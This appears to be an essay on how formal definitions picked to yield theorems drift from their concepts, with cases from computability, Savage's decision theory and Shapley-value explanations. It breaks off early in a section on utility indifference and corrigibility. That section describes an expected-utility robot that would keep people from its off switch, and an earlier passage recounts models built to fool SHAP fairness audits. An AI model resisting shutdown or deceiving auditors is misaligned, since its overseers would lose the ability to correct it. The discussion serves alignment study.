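# Formal definitions chosen because they yield theorems: how they can misrepresent the concepts they stand for

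## What a formal definition is meant to preserve

A formal definition replaces an informal idea with something mathematics can handle. Scientists and philosophers have long made such replacements. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, have made them for ideas such as "low impact", "power" and "accepts correction", usually because they want to prove theorems. To prove that a machine will accept correction, for example, they first need a mathematical definition of accepting correction. But an informal idea rarely has only one possible definition, and the candidates differ in how well they fit the idea and in how much anyone can prove with them. A researcher who wants theorems has a motive to pick the candidate that yields them.

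A few terms help to describe the problem. The informal idea is the *target concept*, and the mathematical definition that someone offers in its place is a *formalization*. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a formalization agrees with the target concept on the cases and purposes that matter. *Provability* is how readily it supports general theorems with manageable proofs. *Drift* is loss of faithfulness that arises because somebody chose or altered a definition to make a theorem provable. (Machine-learning engineers use "drift" for data that change over time, which is a different matter.)

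Suppose a town has ten households, nine earning 30,000 a year and one earning 1,030,000. The mean income is 130,000, which is far from what any household earns. The median, the income in the middle of the ranking, is 30,000, and most people asking what a typical household earns would want that number. But the mean is much easier to prove things about. The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, so an economist can split household income into the pay of a first and a second earner, study each, and add the results. Medians don't always add this way. If the first earners in three households make 0, 0 and 3, and the second earners make 0, 3 and 0, both medians are 0, but the household totals are 0, 3 and 3, with a median of 3. An economist who wants general theorems will therefore use the mean. If those theorems are then cited as results about the typical household, the definition has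 drifted from the concept it stands for.

### Carnap's four criteria

The standard account of such replacements comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap called the process explication, in which an exact concept, the *explicatum*, replaces an inexact one, the *explicandum*. The explicandum corresponds to the target concept and the explicatum to the formalization, although an explicatum need not be mathematical. For example, in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, Pinder (2018) counts the new definition of "planet" as an explication. Astronomers drew it up after they found Eris, an object more massive than Pluto, and it excluded both.

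Carnap judged an explicatum, the concept that replaces an older one, by four criteria, each a matter of degree: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity means that people can use the new concept in most cases where they had used the old one, though Carnap added that "considerable differences are permitted". Exactness means that explicit rules govern the new concept's use and connect it to a system of other concepts. Simplicity matters only when candidates do equally well on the other three. Fruitfulness matters most for this report. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, quote Carnap as wanting a concept that helps people formulate many universal statements, meaning empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one.

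Sometimes one concept does well on every count. Carnap's example was the step from "warmer", as felt on the skin, to temperature. In most cases, the thing that feels warmer has the higher temperature, and temperature also appears in simple laws about gases. By contrast, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, while the zoologists' replacement, which Carnap labelled *Piscis*, left them out. Carnap held that these two concepts do not even roughly coincide, but that the zoologists still chose well because they could state more laws about *Piscis*.

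The conflict arises because a general theorem has to hold in every case its definition admits, while ordinary concepts are full of exceptions and borderline cases that a proof must deal with. Leaving these cases out of the definition shortens the proof. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace a long example through ancient logic, in which each step was more exact but covered less. The debates in Plato's Academy used many kinds of argument, including analogy and induction. Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument kept only arguments whose conclusion follows by necessity, and his formal system then kept only those with two premises and sentences of forms such as "All A is B".

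Dutilh Novaes and Reck go further and call the conflict a paradox. They argue that a formalization must match its target to count as a formalization of it, but teaches something new only where it offers what the informal concept could not. They declined a referee's milder suggestion that these are ordinary trade-offs between criteria. The milder view looks right, at least if "match" means covering the same cases. Fruitfulness and faithfulness often conflict, but they don't have to. The formalization of computability, discussed below, fits its target extremely well and has also led to a great many theorems.

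A definition *overgenerates* if it admits things that the target concept excludes, and *undergenerates* if it leaves out things that the concept includes. Dutilh Novaes and Reck read the usual first-order axioms for arithmetic as doing both, because structures with extra "numbers" satisfy the axioms and some truths about the ordinary numbers do not follow from them. The extreme case of overgeneration is a *degenerate solution*, which satisfies the definition but is plainly not an instance of the target concept.

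The first step in formalizing a concept is to specify which concept is meant. Carnap recommended starting with examples of intended and unintended uses, and his own work on confirmation shows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, recounts that "the evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean either that the hypothesis is highly probable given the evidence, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or that the evidence raises its probability, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). If the threshold is 0.9, evidence that lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 0.95 to 0.92 confirms it in the first sense but counts against it in the second. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few truisms about confirmation together imply that everything confirms everything. Carnap's explanation was that some of the truisms hold for one sense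 and some for the other. He admitted that parts of the first edition of his own book had confused the two.

### Strawson's objection

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that explication, which replaces an ordinary concept with an exact scientific one, missed the point of most philosophical questions. He wrote in 1963 that giving the exact concept to someone puzzled by the ordinary one changes the subject and leaves the puzzle unsolved. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

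Pinder illustrates the argument with Carnap's own example. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and neither person seems to be wrong, so perhaps the plate is neither. If they talk about temperature instead, they can settle who is right with a thermometer, but the switch doesn't explain where the original reasoning went wrong. It avoids the puzzle because "temperature" is narrower than "warm", which people use both for a property of the plate and for how the plate feels.

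Carnap replied by comparing natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but crude at each. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses her of dodging the question of how to use a pocketknife properly. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, observes a problem with this analogy. The bacteriologist never had a question about the pocketknife, but Strawson's questioner is asking about natural language itself.

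Maher offers a better defence of formalization. Trying to formalize a claim often exposes an ambiguity. If the formalization has agreed with the target concept elsewhere, that is some reason to trust it in the new case. One can also translate the finished proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still persuades. Maher applied this approach to an old claim that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when something turns out to be both F and G. Formalizing the claim showed that it had left out the background evidence. Maher proved the formal version false when there is no background evidence, and he found that the proof also made sense in informal terms. Pinder points out that this defence depends on keeping the old concept in use beside the new one, because otherwise there is nothing to translate the proof back into.

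How much Strawson's objection matters depends on whether anyone still needs the old concept. Astronomers wanted a sensible way to sort objects in the sky and could give up the old concept of "planet". A developer who asks whether an AI system will accept correction is much closer to Strawson's questioner, because she still needs the concept she asked about. A theorem about a related property helps her only to the extent that someone has shown that the two properties agree in the cases that matter to her.

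### Computability, the standard success

Logicians in the 1920s and 1930s wanted to know whether there is a mechanical method for deciding if a given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable. Producing such a method would have settled the question, but proving that none exists required a definition that covered every possible method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the informal notion of a method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, finishing in finitely many steps, with no insight or ingenuity. That notion was too imprecise for such a proof because it relies on terms like "insight", which have no mathematical definition.

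An early candidate was the class of primitive recursive functions, dating from 1923. Roughly, these are the functions computable with loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. They are easy to reason about because every such computation finishes. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that is not primitive recursive even though a person can compute it by rote, so the definition was too narrow.

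In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed two broader definitions, one using a more general kind of recursion and one using repeated substitution of symbols. Alan Turing independently proposed a third, based on his abstract machines. All three define the same class of functions on positive integers, and so has every serious proposal since. Church took the agreement of such different definitions as evidence that they had captured the informal notion. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The logician Georg Kreisel asked, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" Equivalence proofs don't exclude it, because they show only that the definitions agree with each other, and all of them could be wrong in the same way.

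Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, stresses that a Turing machine is a model of a man writing on paper at a desk, not a design for a computer. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, started from the human calculator and broke the work into operations so elementary that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. The calculator sees only a limited number of squares of paper at once and is in one of finitely many states of mind. A single operation changes at most one symbol, or moves attention to a square within a fixed distance of one already in view, and it may change the state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next operation. Turing then described a machine that does the same work, with one internal configuration for each state of mind.

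Turing defended the limits one by one. A calculator can recognise a distant square at a glance if its label is short, and the argument still holds. But nobody can pick out Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper without comparing the digits one at a time, which is again a series of small steps. For readers uneasy about "states of mind", he replaced the state of mind with a written note, imagining a calculator who does one step per sitting and leaves a note saying how to go on.

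According to Church, Kurt Gödel called the substitution-based definition "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version. The two definitions cover the same functions, so a difference in coverage could not have persuaded him. Turing had given an argument that his definition was faithful to the concept it stood for. Emil Post, who had reached much the same analysis as Turing, complained that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

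A proof alone cannot establish that a formal definition captures an informal notion. In 2008, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich proved a statement they called Church's thesis from four axioms about computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that their statement never mentions the informal notion. Even if it did, no proof from the axioms could settle whether they describe that notion correctly. Calculability, the standard example of a successful formal definition, also had more than one informal target. De Benedetto (2021), in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, traces two axiomatic accounts of calculability back to two informal analyses, Turing's and Andrey Kolmogorov's, and argues that they sharpen the idea into different concepts.

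### Kreisel's squeezing argument

A theorem can sometimes help show that a definition is faithful. Kreisel gave the model example in a 1967 paper, which *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) identifies as the classic source. His example was logical validity. A sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation, but textbooks define validity as truth in every structure whose domain is a set. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. A sentence might therefore be true in every structure whose domain is a set but false in a structure with a larger domain, and the textbook definition would wrongly count it as valid. Kreisel argued against this possibility.

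1. Every sentence that the standard rules of proof can derive is valid in the informal sense. One sees this by inspecting the axioms and rules.
2. Every sentence that is valid in the informal sense is true in all set-sized structures, because those are some of the interpretations.
3. Every first-order sentence that is true in all set-sized structures is derivable by the standard rules. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

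The informal notion therefore lies between two formal ones. The theorem shows that those two are the same, so all three coincide, which removes the worry about giant structures.

The mathematician Timothy Chow describes the general pattern in a mailing-list post, *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016). Anyone who grants that a concept must include everything in one precise set, and nothing outside another, can prove things about whatever lies between them. He insists that granting this is not mathematics. In Kreisel's argument, steps 1 and 2 rest on judgement and only step 3 is a theorem. But the judgements are modest, since they require people to agree only on one sufficient condition for validity and one necessary condition, without defining it.

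The method works only if the two formal notions coincide, and often they do not. Second-order logic, which also quantifies over properties, has no complete set of proof rules, so the gap stays open. The target concept also needs a definite boundary. In *Squeezing arguments*, Smith (2010) argues that a concept can have one even when people explain it loosely, and uses computability as his example. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), he argues that a squeeze works for computability too, though he concedes that this is a minority view. "Low impact" probably lacks such a sharp boundary. Even so, it is useful to find a clearly sufficient condition and a clearly necessary one, because the gap between them shows how much room a proposed definition has to go wrong.

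### False theorems, idealizations, unfaithful definitions and drift

Someone who distrusts a formal result about an informal idea may have quite different complaints in mind, and they call for different remedies.

The theorem may be false. For example, if an economist claimed that median household income equals the sum of the earners' medians, the three households above would be a counterexample. Checking the proof catches only this kind of mistake. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is never enough to make a proof valuable. They quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who says that, apart from outright mistakes, the hardest part of checking a proof is usually dealing with inadequate definitions.

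A definition may also be a deliberate idealization. Turing's calculator is a person who never tires and never runs out of paper. No such person exists, but nobody is misled, because the simplification is obvious and readers can work out which conclusions still hold for real people. Turing's main conclusion still holds, because a real person with less paper also cannot do the tasks he showed to be impossible for the ideal calculator.

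A definition can also misrepresent a concept because someone overlooked a case. Defining the computable functions as the primitive recursive ones, for example, leaves out functions like Ackermann's, which are computable but not primitive recursive. A lack of data can lead to a similar mistake, as when a statistical office reports mean income as "typical" because it has only payroll totals.

Drift occurs when a definition misrepresents its concept because a proof required it to. The economist tries the median, finds that the addition law fails, switches to the mean, and goes on writing about the typical household. The change may be a whole new definition or a *structural axiom*, a condition added because the proof needs it and not because the target concept does. Drift is worth studying separately because, while an oversight can affect any case, drift removes the cases that made the proof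 hard, and those may be the ones that made people care about the concept. It is also hard for readers to spot, since the theorem is true and a finished paper states its definitions first, as though they had been chosen before the proof.

A definition that came out of a proof can still be a good one, and the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos collected examples. Whether a definition misrepresents a concept depends on how it is used. A tax office forecasting revenue from a flat tax should use mean income, even if people first adopted the mean because it yielded a theorem. People go wrong when they use a result about the formal definition to answer a question about the original concept.

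### Utility, policies, MDPs and proof assistants

The alignment cases use a few ideas from decision theory. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the *expected utility* of an action. Suppose a delivery robot assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 6 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. A fast route that delivers on time with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses the parcel has expected utility 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A slow route that always delivers late has expected utility 6, so the robot takes the fast one. The robot's choices depend only on how expected utilities compare, so adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change its choices.

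A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, extends this to many steps. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in every state. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is the expected total of its rewards,

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

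where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so any history that matters has to be part of the state. A robot that received an order to stop ten minutes ago is in a different state from one that did not only if the modeller chose states that record the order.

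A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The user supplies the definitions, the statement and the proof, and if Lean accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms. Lean does not check whether the definitions match anything outside the file. If someone defined "typical income" as the mean, Lean would accept a proof that "typical income" obeys the addition law.

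## How the search for a theorem changes a definition

A definition has drifted if it disagrees with the target concept on cases that matter for its intended use, and its author passed over a more faithful definition because the proof would not work with it. Choosing the more convenient of two equally faithful definitions is not drift. Readers can often detect drift without knowing the author's motives by substituting the more faithful definition into the proof and looking for the line that fails.

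### Five routes

Suppose a researcher wants to prove that a city's bus service is reliable. Riders call a service reliable, roughly, when they can count on it to get them where they need to be on time. At least five kinds of change to this definition could make her proof easier.

She could narrow the domain until the proof works. On ordinary days each delay is small and has little effect on the others, but in snow one stuck bus holds up the whole line and her equations no longer hold. So she proves her result for days without snow. A single argument can then cover every remaining case, but the concept no longer includes the days on which riders most need to know if the bus will come. This does no harm as long as everyone who cites the result also cites the restriction. University College, Oxford's *PPE Centenary Professorship Lecture 2025 slides* (2025) describe how economists lose sight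 of such restrictions. They argue that the drive for exactness pushes economics to study "small worlds", meaning simplified and closed situations, and to treat real settings as if they were small worlds.

A structural axiom is included because the proof needs it. For example, a theorist defining reliability for a bus service may need perfectly even gaps between buses for her proof, so she assumes that the depot can release a bus at any instant. This guarantees that the schedule she wants to construct exists, but the idea of reliability doesn't require such a depot, and the theorem doesn't apply to a real service with twenty buses and fixed shifts. Readers can easily miss this because the axiom is listed with others that do express the concept, and the whole list looks like an analysis of reliability.

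Averaging over a convenient distribution helps when individual cases differ too much for one statement to cover them. For example, someone might define a transit service's reliability as a short average wait for riders who arrive evenly through the day. This makes the calculation easy because irregularities cancel, but if most riders travel at eight in the morning, the service can leave them waiting a long time and still score well. The result depends on a distribution that nobody has justified. POWER, a formal measure of power from AI alignment, similarly averages over reward functions.

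She could also assume the hardest part of the concept as given. Suppose she defines a service as reliable if no rider's delay exceeds what that rider can tolerate, and assumes a function that lists the tolerable delay for every rider and trip. This gives her a clean optimization problem to prove a theorem about, but it leaves out the difficult part of the concept, which was working out what riders can tolerate. The theorem can still be useful, since it shows what would follow if someone supplied the function. Impact measures, which penalize an AI system for changing the world, similarly often need a designer to supply the baseline for measuring change.

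Finally, she could write the conclusion into the definition. If a reliable service is one that keeps to its timetable, and the timetable lists the times when buses usually turn up, then almost every service is reliable. The proof takes one line, but the concept now rules out almost nothing. For a real example, Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* recounts that early theorists defined preferring A to B as being willing to incur a cost to choose A. If whatever people choose under pressure counts as what they prefer, it follows almost at once that everyone can rank any two options, and nobody has to argue that rational people can. Utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's utilities so that two outcomes are equal, raises a similar question about how much the resulting theorem adds.

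### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage tried to show that rational people maximize expected utility. Joyce (1999) writes in *Savage's Theory* that Savage took his axioms to be norms of rationality that one could accept without already accepting the rule of maximizing expected utility. Anyone who accepted the axioms would then have a reason to accept the rule.

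Savage described a decision using *states* (the ways the world might be), *outcomes*, and *acts*, which assign an outcome to every state. In one of his examples, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
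| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |

Informally, the theorem says that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, then she chooses as though she had a probability P for each state and a utility u for each outcome, and ranked every act f by

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

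The preferences determine P completely and u up to the choice of zero and unit. This is remarkable because the axioms mention neither probabilities nor utilities.

Some of the axioms look like demands of rationality. One requires preferences to be transitive, so that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires her to ignore states in which two acts have the same outcome when she compares them. But the proof also needs other axioms. Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, separated "pure" axioms of rationality from structural ones. By his criterion, an axiom is pure if, whenever a collection of acts and preferences satisfies it, every smaller collection within it does too. Transitivity is pure, because deleting options from a transitive ranking leaves a transitive ranking. An axiom that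 requires certain acts or states to exist typically isn't, because a smaller collection may leave them out.

The proof requires *constant acts*, which produce the same outcome in every state. Savage needs them to compare outcomes, since he counts one outcome as better than another when the person prefers getting the first in every state to getting the second in every state. In the omelet example, one constant act produces a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten, and another ruins the omelet even when the egg is fresh. Suppes called such acts "totally unrealizable" and knew of no comparable theory, his own included, that did without them. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that the cook has to take these impossible acts seriously enough to rank them against real possibilities, not just imagine them.

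Describing outcomes more carefully makes the trouble worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that Savage wants an outcome to have the same value in every state in which it occurs. Lemonade is nicer on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also counts every possible assignment of outcomes to states as an act, including one that delivers lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

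The other structural demand is that there be infinitely many states. One axiom implies that the person can divide the states into events as improbable as she likes, which is impossible with finitely many. Savage's own omelet example has only two states, so the cook's preferences put some limits on his probabilities but don't determine them, and the theorem does not cover the example as it stands. Suppes saw nothing in the concept of a rational decision that required infinitely many states, and regarded the axiom as a limit on where the theory applies.

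Suppes had tried to drop the structural axioms and keep only the pure ones. He took a simple case, with finitely many acts and only two states of equal probability, and looked for axioms that would single out preferences fitting expected utility. He and the logician Dana Scott proved that no finite list of first-order axioms could do this if none of them asserted that something exists. An infinite list is possible, but the one he could write down only catalogued the admissible rankings and explained nothing. With structural axioms, Savage got a short list and a unique answer.

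Savage's theory also has an assumed component. Encyclopedia.com's article describes a man deciding whether to drink at a party before he drives home. If he has an accident, drinking is worth −100 and abstaining −101. Otherwise, drinking is worth 1 and abstaining 0. Drinking is better by one in both states, so the sure-thing principle appears to recommend it. This is terrible advice because drinking makes an accident more likely. The principle is sensible only if the acts don't affect the probabilities of the states, so the modeller has to choose states for which this is true. The Stanford entry objects that she must then already know which states the man considers independent of his acts. That is information about his beliefs, which Savage wanted to infer from preferences.

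Defenders have good replies to part of this. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* treats the rich set of acts as an idealization and argues that imagining attitudes to impossible acts often helps to settle which realistic ones to perform. The demand for many states is easier still to meet, since one can split any event in two by tossing a coin, and then split it again. (Suppes rejected independent randomizing devices as a *deus ex machina*, because Savage wanted a theory for decisions in which they have no natural place.)

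A more ambitious defence is that a rational person need not have all these preferences, as long as the ones she has can be extended to a complete ranking that obeys the axioms. Joyce thinks this reading suits a rival theorem that needs no constant acts, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. The extension reading is a much more plausible account of what rationality could demand than Savage's. But it weakens the conclusion, because a person's actual preferences usually have many extensions. She then has a set of probability and utility functions, and what she should do may depend on which of these functions are used.

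### Shapley values as explanations

Savage at least argued about rationality, the concept he began with. In the next case, researchers used a theorem from one field to define a concept in another.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Let v(S) be what a group S of players can earn together, with v(∅) = 0. Imagine that the n players arrive in random order and that each collects the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings. Player i's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all orders:

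φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all groups S without i.

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who always contribute equally get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
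- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each.

To explain a machine-learning model's output, researchers treat the input features as players. The "earnings" of a set of features are the model's expected output when only those features are known, minus its average output. The features' shares then add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known method of this kind.

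Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero, and the input is x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0.5. The output is 2, but the expected output is 0 until both features are known. Each feature therefore adds 0 if it is revealed first and 2 if it is revealed second, and its share is the average of the two, which is 1. These equal shares don't mean that the features have equal influence on the output. Raising x₁ by one unit increases the output by 0.5, while raising x₂ by one unit increases it by 4.

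*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the shares are equal for any product of independent features centred on zero. It also gives an example with one feature, x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², and the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a share of +2. She might conclude that a higher x would help her, but 2 is the maximum score, so any change in x would lower hers.

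Kumar and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the additivity axiom. They quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and dummy. Without additivity, the solution is not unique, because giving dummy features nothing and splitting the total equally among the rest also satisfies the remaining axioms. Additivity is therefore close to a structural axiom. But it is justified in linear models, where a feature's share equals its coefficient times its value's distance from the average, which is what most people would want.

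Researchers also assume convenient distributions. SHAP is defined using the model's expected output given the known features, which depends on how the features are related. KernelSHAP, a common algorithm for estimating SHAP values, assumes that the features are independent. If one feature is always the product of two others, the algorithm gives the model combinations of values that can never occur, and the explanation depends on the model's output for them. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs, so the explanations made the models look fair.

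A method that respects the relations between features has a different problem, *representation dependence*, in which the result changes when someone describes the same situation differently. Suppose feature A alone is worth 6, feature B alone is worth 0, and both together are worth 12. Their shares are 9 and 3. If B is listed twice under two names, Kumar and colleagues' formulas raise A's share to 10 and give each copy of B a share of 1, although the predictions haven't changed. If B were a protected characteristic and the copy a perfect proxy for it, fairness audits with and without the copy would report different numbers for what is in effect the same model.

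### The critics' theorems and the replies

Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), tested exact Shapley values against a logical standard, under which a feature is relevant if it appears in some irreducible rule that guarantees the prediction. They found functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value or a relevant one gets zero. In some cases both happen, and the irrelevant feature looks more important than the relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables. Better estimation can't remove these errors because they come from the definition.

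In a small example, a bank approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and all four combinations are equally common, so it approves three quarters of applicants. Ann has a high income and no guarantor. Her income alone guarantees approval, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant by the logical standard, but its Shapley value is −1/8, and her income's is 3/8. A defender could say that −1/8 is sensible because lacking a guarantor does lower an applicant's chances when nothing else is known, and that the critics' definition of "relevant" is also a formal one that they chose. A score of zero for a feature that the rule needs is harder to defend, at least if people use the scores to decide which features to examine.

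*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) starts from the tasks that people use attributions for. One task, recourse, is to find out whether raising a feature would raise the output. Another is to find out whether a model depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem covers every method whose attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average (completeness) and treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions (linearity). SHAP has both properties. It shows that, for reasonably flexible model classes, including ordinary neural networks, no test based only on such attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing.

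The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness makes the attribution equal to f(x) minus the average of f. Changing the model far from x moves the average, which can give the attribution any value without changing how the model behaves near x. A model that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution. Completeness made the method look principled, but it makes the attribution depend on distant inputs that are irrelevant to whether the model rises or falls near x.

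This is a worst-case result, and attribution might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also proved that, for a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient and under their conditions, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, and SHAP came close to random guessing on both tasks. Simple methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, by changing the feature and watching the output.

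Supporters of Shapley values have mostly replied by narrowing the claim or changing the underlying game. Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right way to treat missing features depends on the application. Frye and colleagues gave up symmetry and counted only orders in which causes come before their effects. This deals with duplicated features but requires someone to supply the causal knowledge. Even the critics have kept part of the framework. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested that Shapley's formula goes wrong because it includes sets of features that it should leave out. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva kept the formula but redefined the value assigned to a set of features, which removed the known misrankings.

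*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) widens the dispute beyond Shapley values. Suppose two models predict equally well, but one relies more on income and the other on spending, which closely tracks income. A faithful ranking of the two features must follow each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one feature above the other. No ranking can do all three. The core proof is four lines long and has been checked in Lean. By 2026, critics had established that Shapley values don't in general reveal what would happen if a feature changed. The uniqueness theorem can't settle the remaining disagreement about what "importance" should mean.

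### The relaxation test

Economists have argued for decades about when an unrealistic assumption is acceptable. Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, thinks that critics of such assumptions are often unfair. A physicist who removes the air from a tube to study gravity also creates an unrealistic situation in order to isolate one cause. Cartwright worries about assumptions that don't isolate a cause and only give a model enough structure to deduce a conclusion, because the conclusion may depend on them.

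In *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (2005), Hindriks calls an assumption a tractability assumption if the problem is intractable without it. In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology* (2006), he distinguishes between the assumption that a factor has no effect and the reason for making that assumption. An economist might assume perfect competition because departures from it hardly matter, or because she can't do the calculation otherwise. The equations are the same either way, but only the first reason gives grounds for believing the result.

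One possible test for telling drift from harmless idealization is to state the conclusion in terms of the target concept, weaken the convenient assumption, and see if the conclusion still holds. One of Hindriks's cases is Robert Solow's measure of productivity growth, the part of output growth that growth in inputs doesn't explain. Suppose output grows by 3%, labour by 2% and capital not at all, and wages make up 60% of revenue. Under perfect competition, labour explains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points of output growth, which leaves 1.8 for productivity. If firms instead charge 25% more than marginal cost, labour's contribution is 1.25 times as large, or 1.5 points, which leaves 1.5 for productivity. The conclusion that productivity grew still holds, but the estimate of how much it grew changes. Hindriks regards finding ways to relax such assumptions as an important source of progress in economics.

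Savage's theorem does fairly well on this test. His proof required the events to form a σ-algebra, a collection closed under countable unions, and he admitted that this "may seem peculiar" in a theory that otherwise avoided such machinery. Gaifman and Liu proved that he didn't need it. They also showed that two constant acts of different value are enough, instead of one for every outcome, provided that each act has finitely many possible outcomes. The constant acts were therefore mostly harmless. But the claim that preferences reveal exact probabilities does depend on an unlimited supply of small events. Without it, the probabilities need not be unique, and mathematicians have found orderings of events over only five states that satisfy the usual axioms of comparative probability but fit no numerical probability.

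Shapley values are not reliable advice about which features to change. They work that way for a linear model, but not for a model as simple as the product of two features. They are still a valid way to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, because they add up to that gap for every model, a property called efficiency.

The test has limits. *Model robustness in economics* (O'Loughlin, 2022) discusses Chiara Lisciandra's objection that replacing a tractability assumption can alter a model's main mathematical structure, so that one is no longer testing the same model. Failing to prove the relaxed version of a theorem also doesn't show that it is false, since showing that requires a counterexample. If a definition already contains the theorem's conclusion, relaxing assumptions does little, because there may be no separate assumption to weaken. It helps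 more to replace the defined word with its definition throughout the theorem. "Every reliable bus service keeps to its timetable" then becomes "every bus service that keeps to its timetable keeps to its timetable". If a definition assumes a component, someone has to try to supply that component, as the bus researcher would by asking riders how long they can wait.

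## Utility indifference as a definition of accepting shutdown

Developers are unlikely to specify an AI system's goals perfectly on the first attempt, so they want to be able to correct it later. But an agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to resist correction. For example, a robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels will deliver fewer if someone switches it off, so it benefits from keeping people away from the switch. *Corrigibility* is the disposition to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown despite this incentive. *Utility indifference*, an early attempt to formalize part of corrigibility, adjusts the agent's utilities so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone shuts it down.

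### The target concept

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described the informal idea before they tried to formalize it. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. The fourth was Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, including at least these:

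- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least to report the damage.
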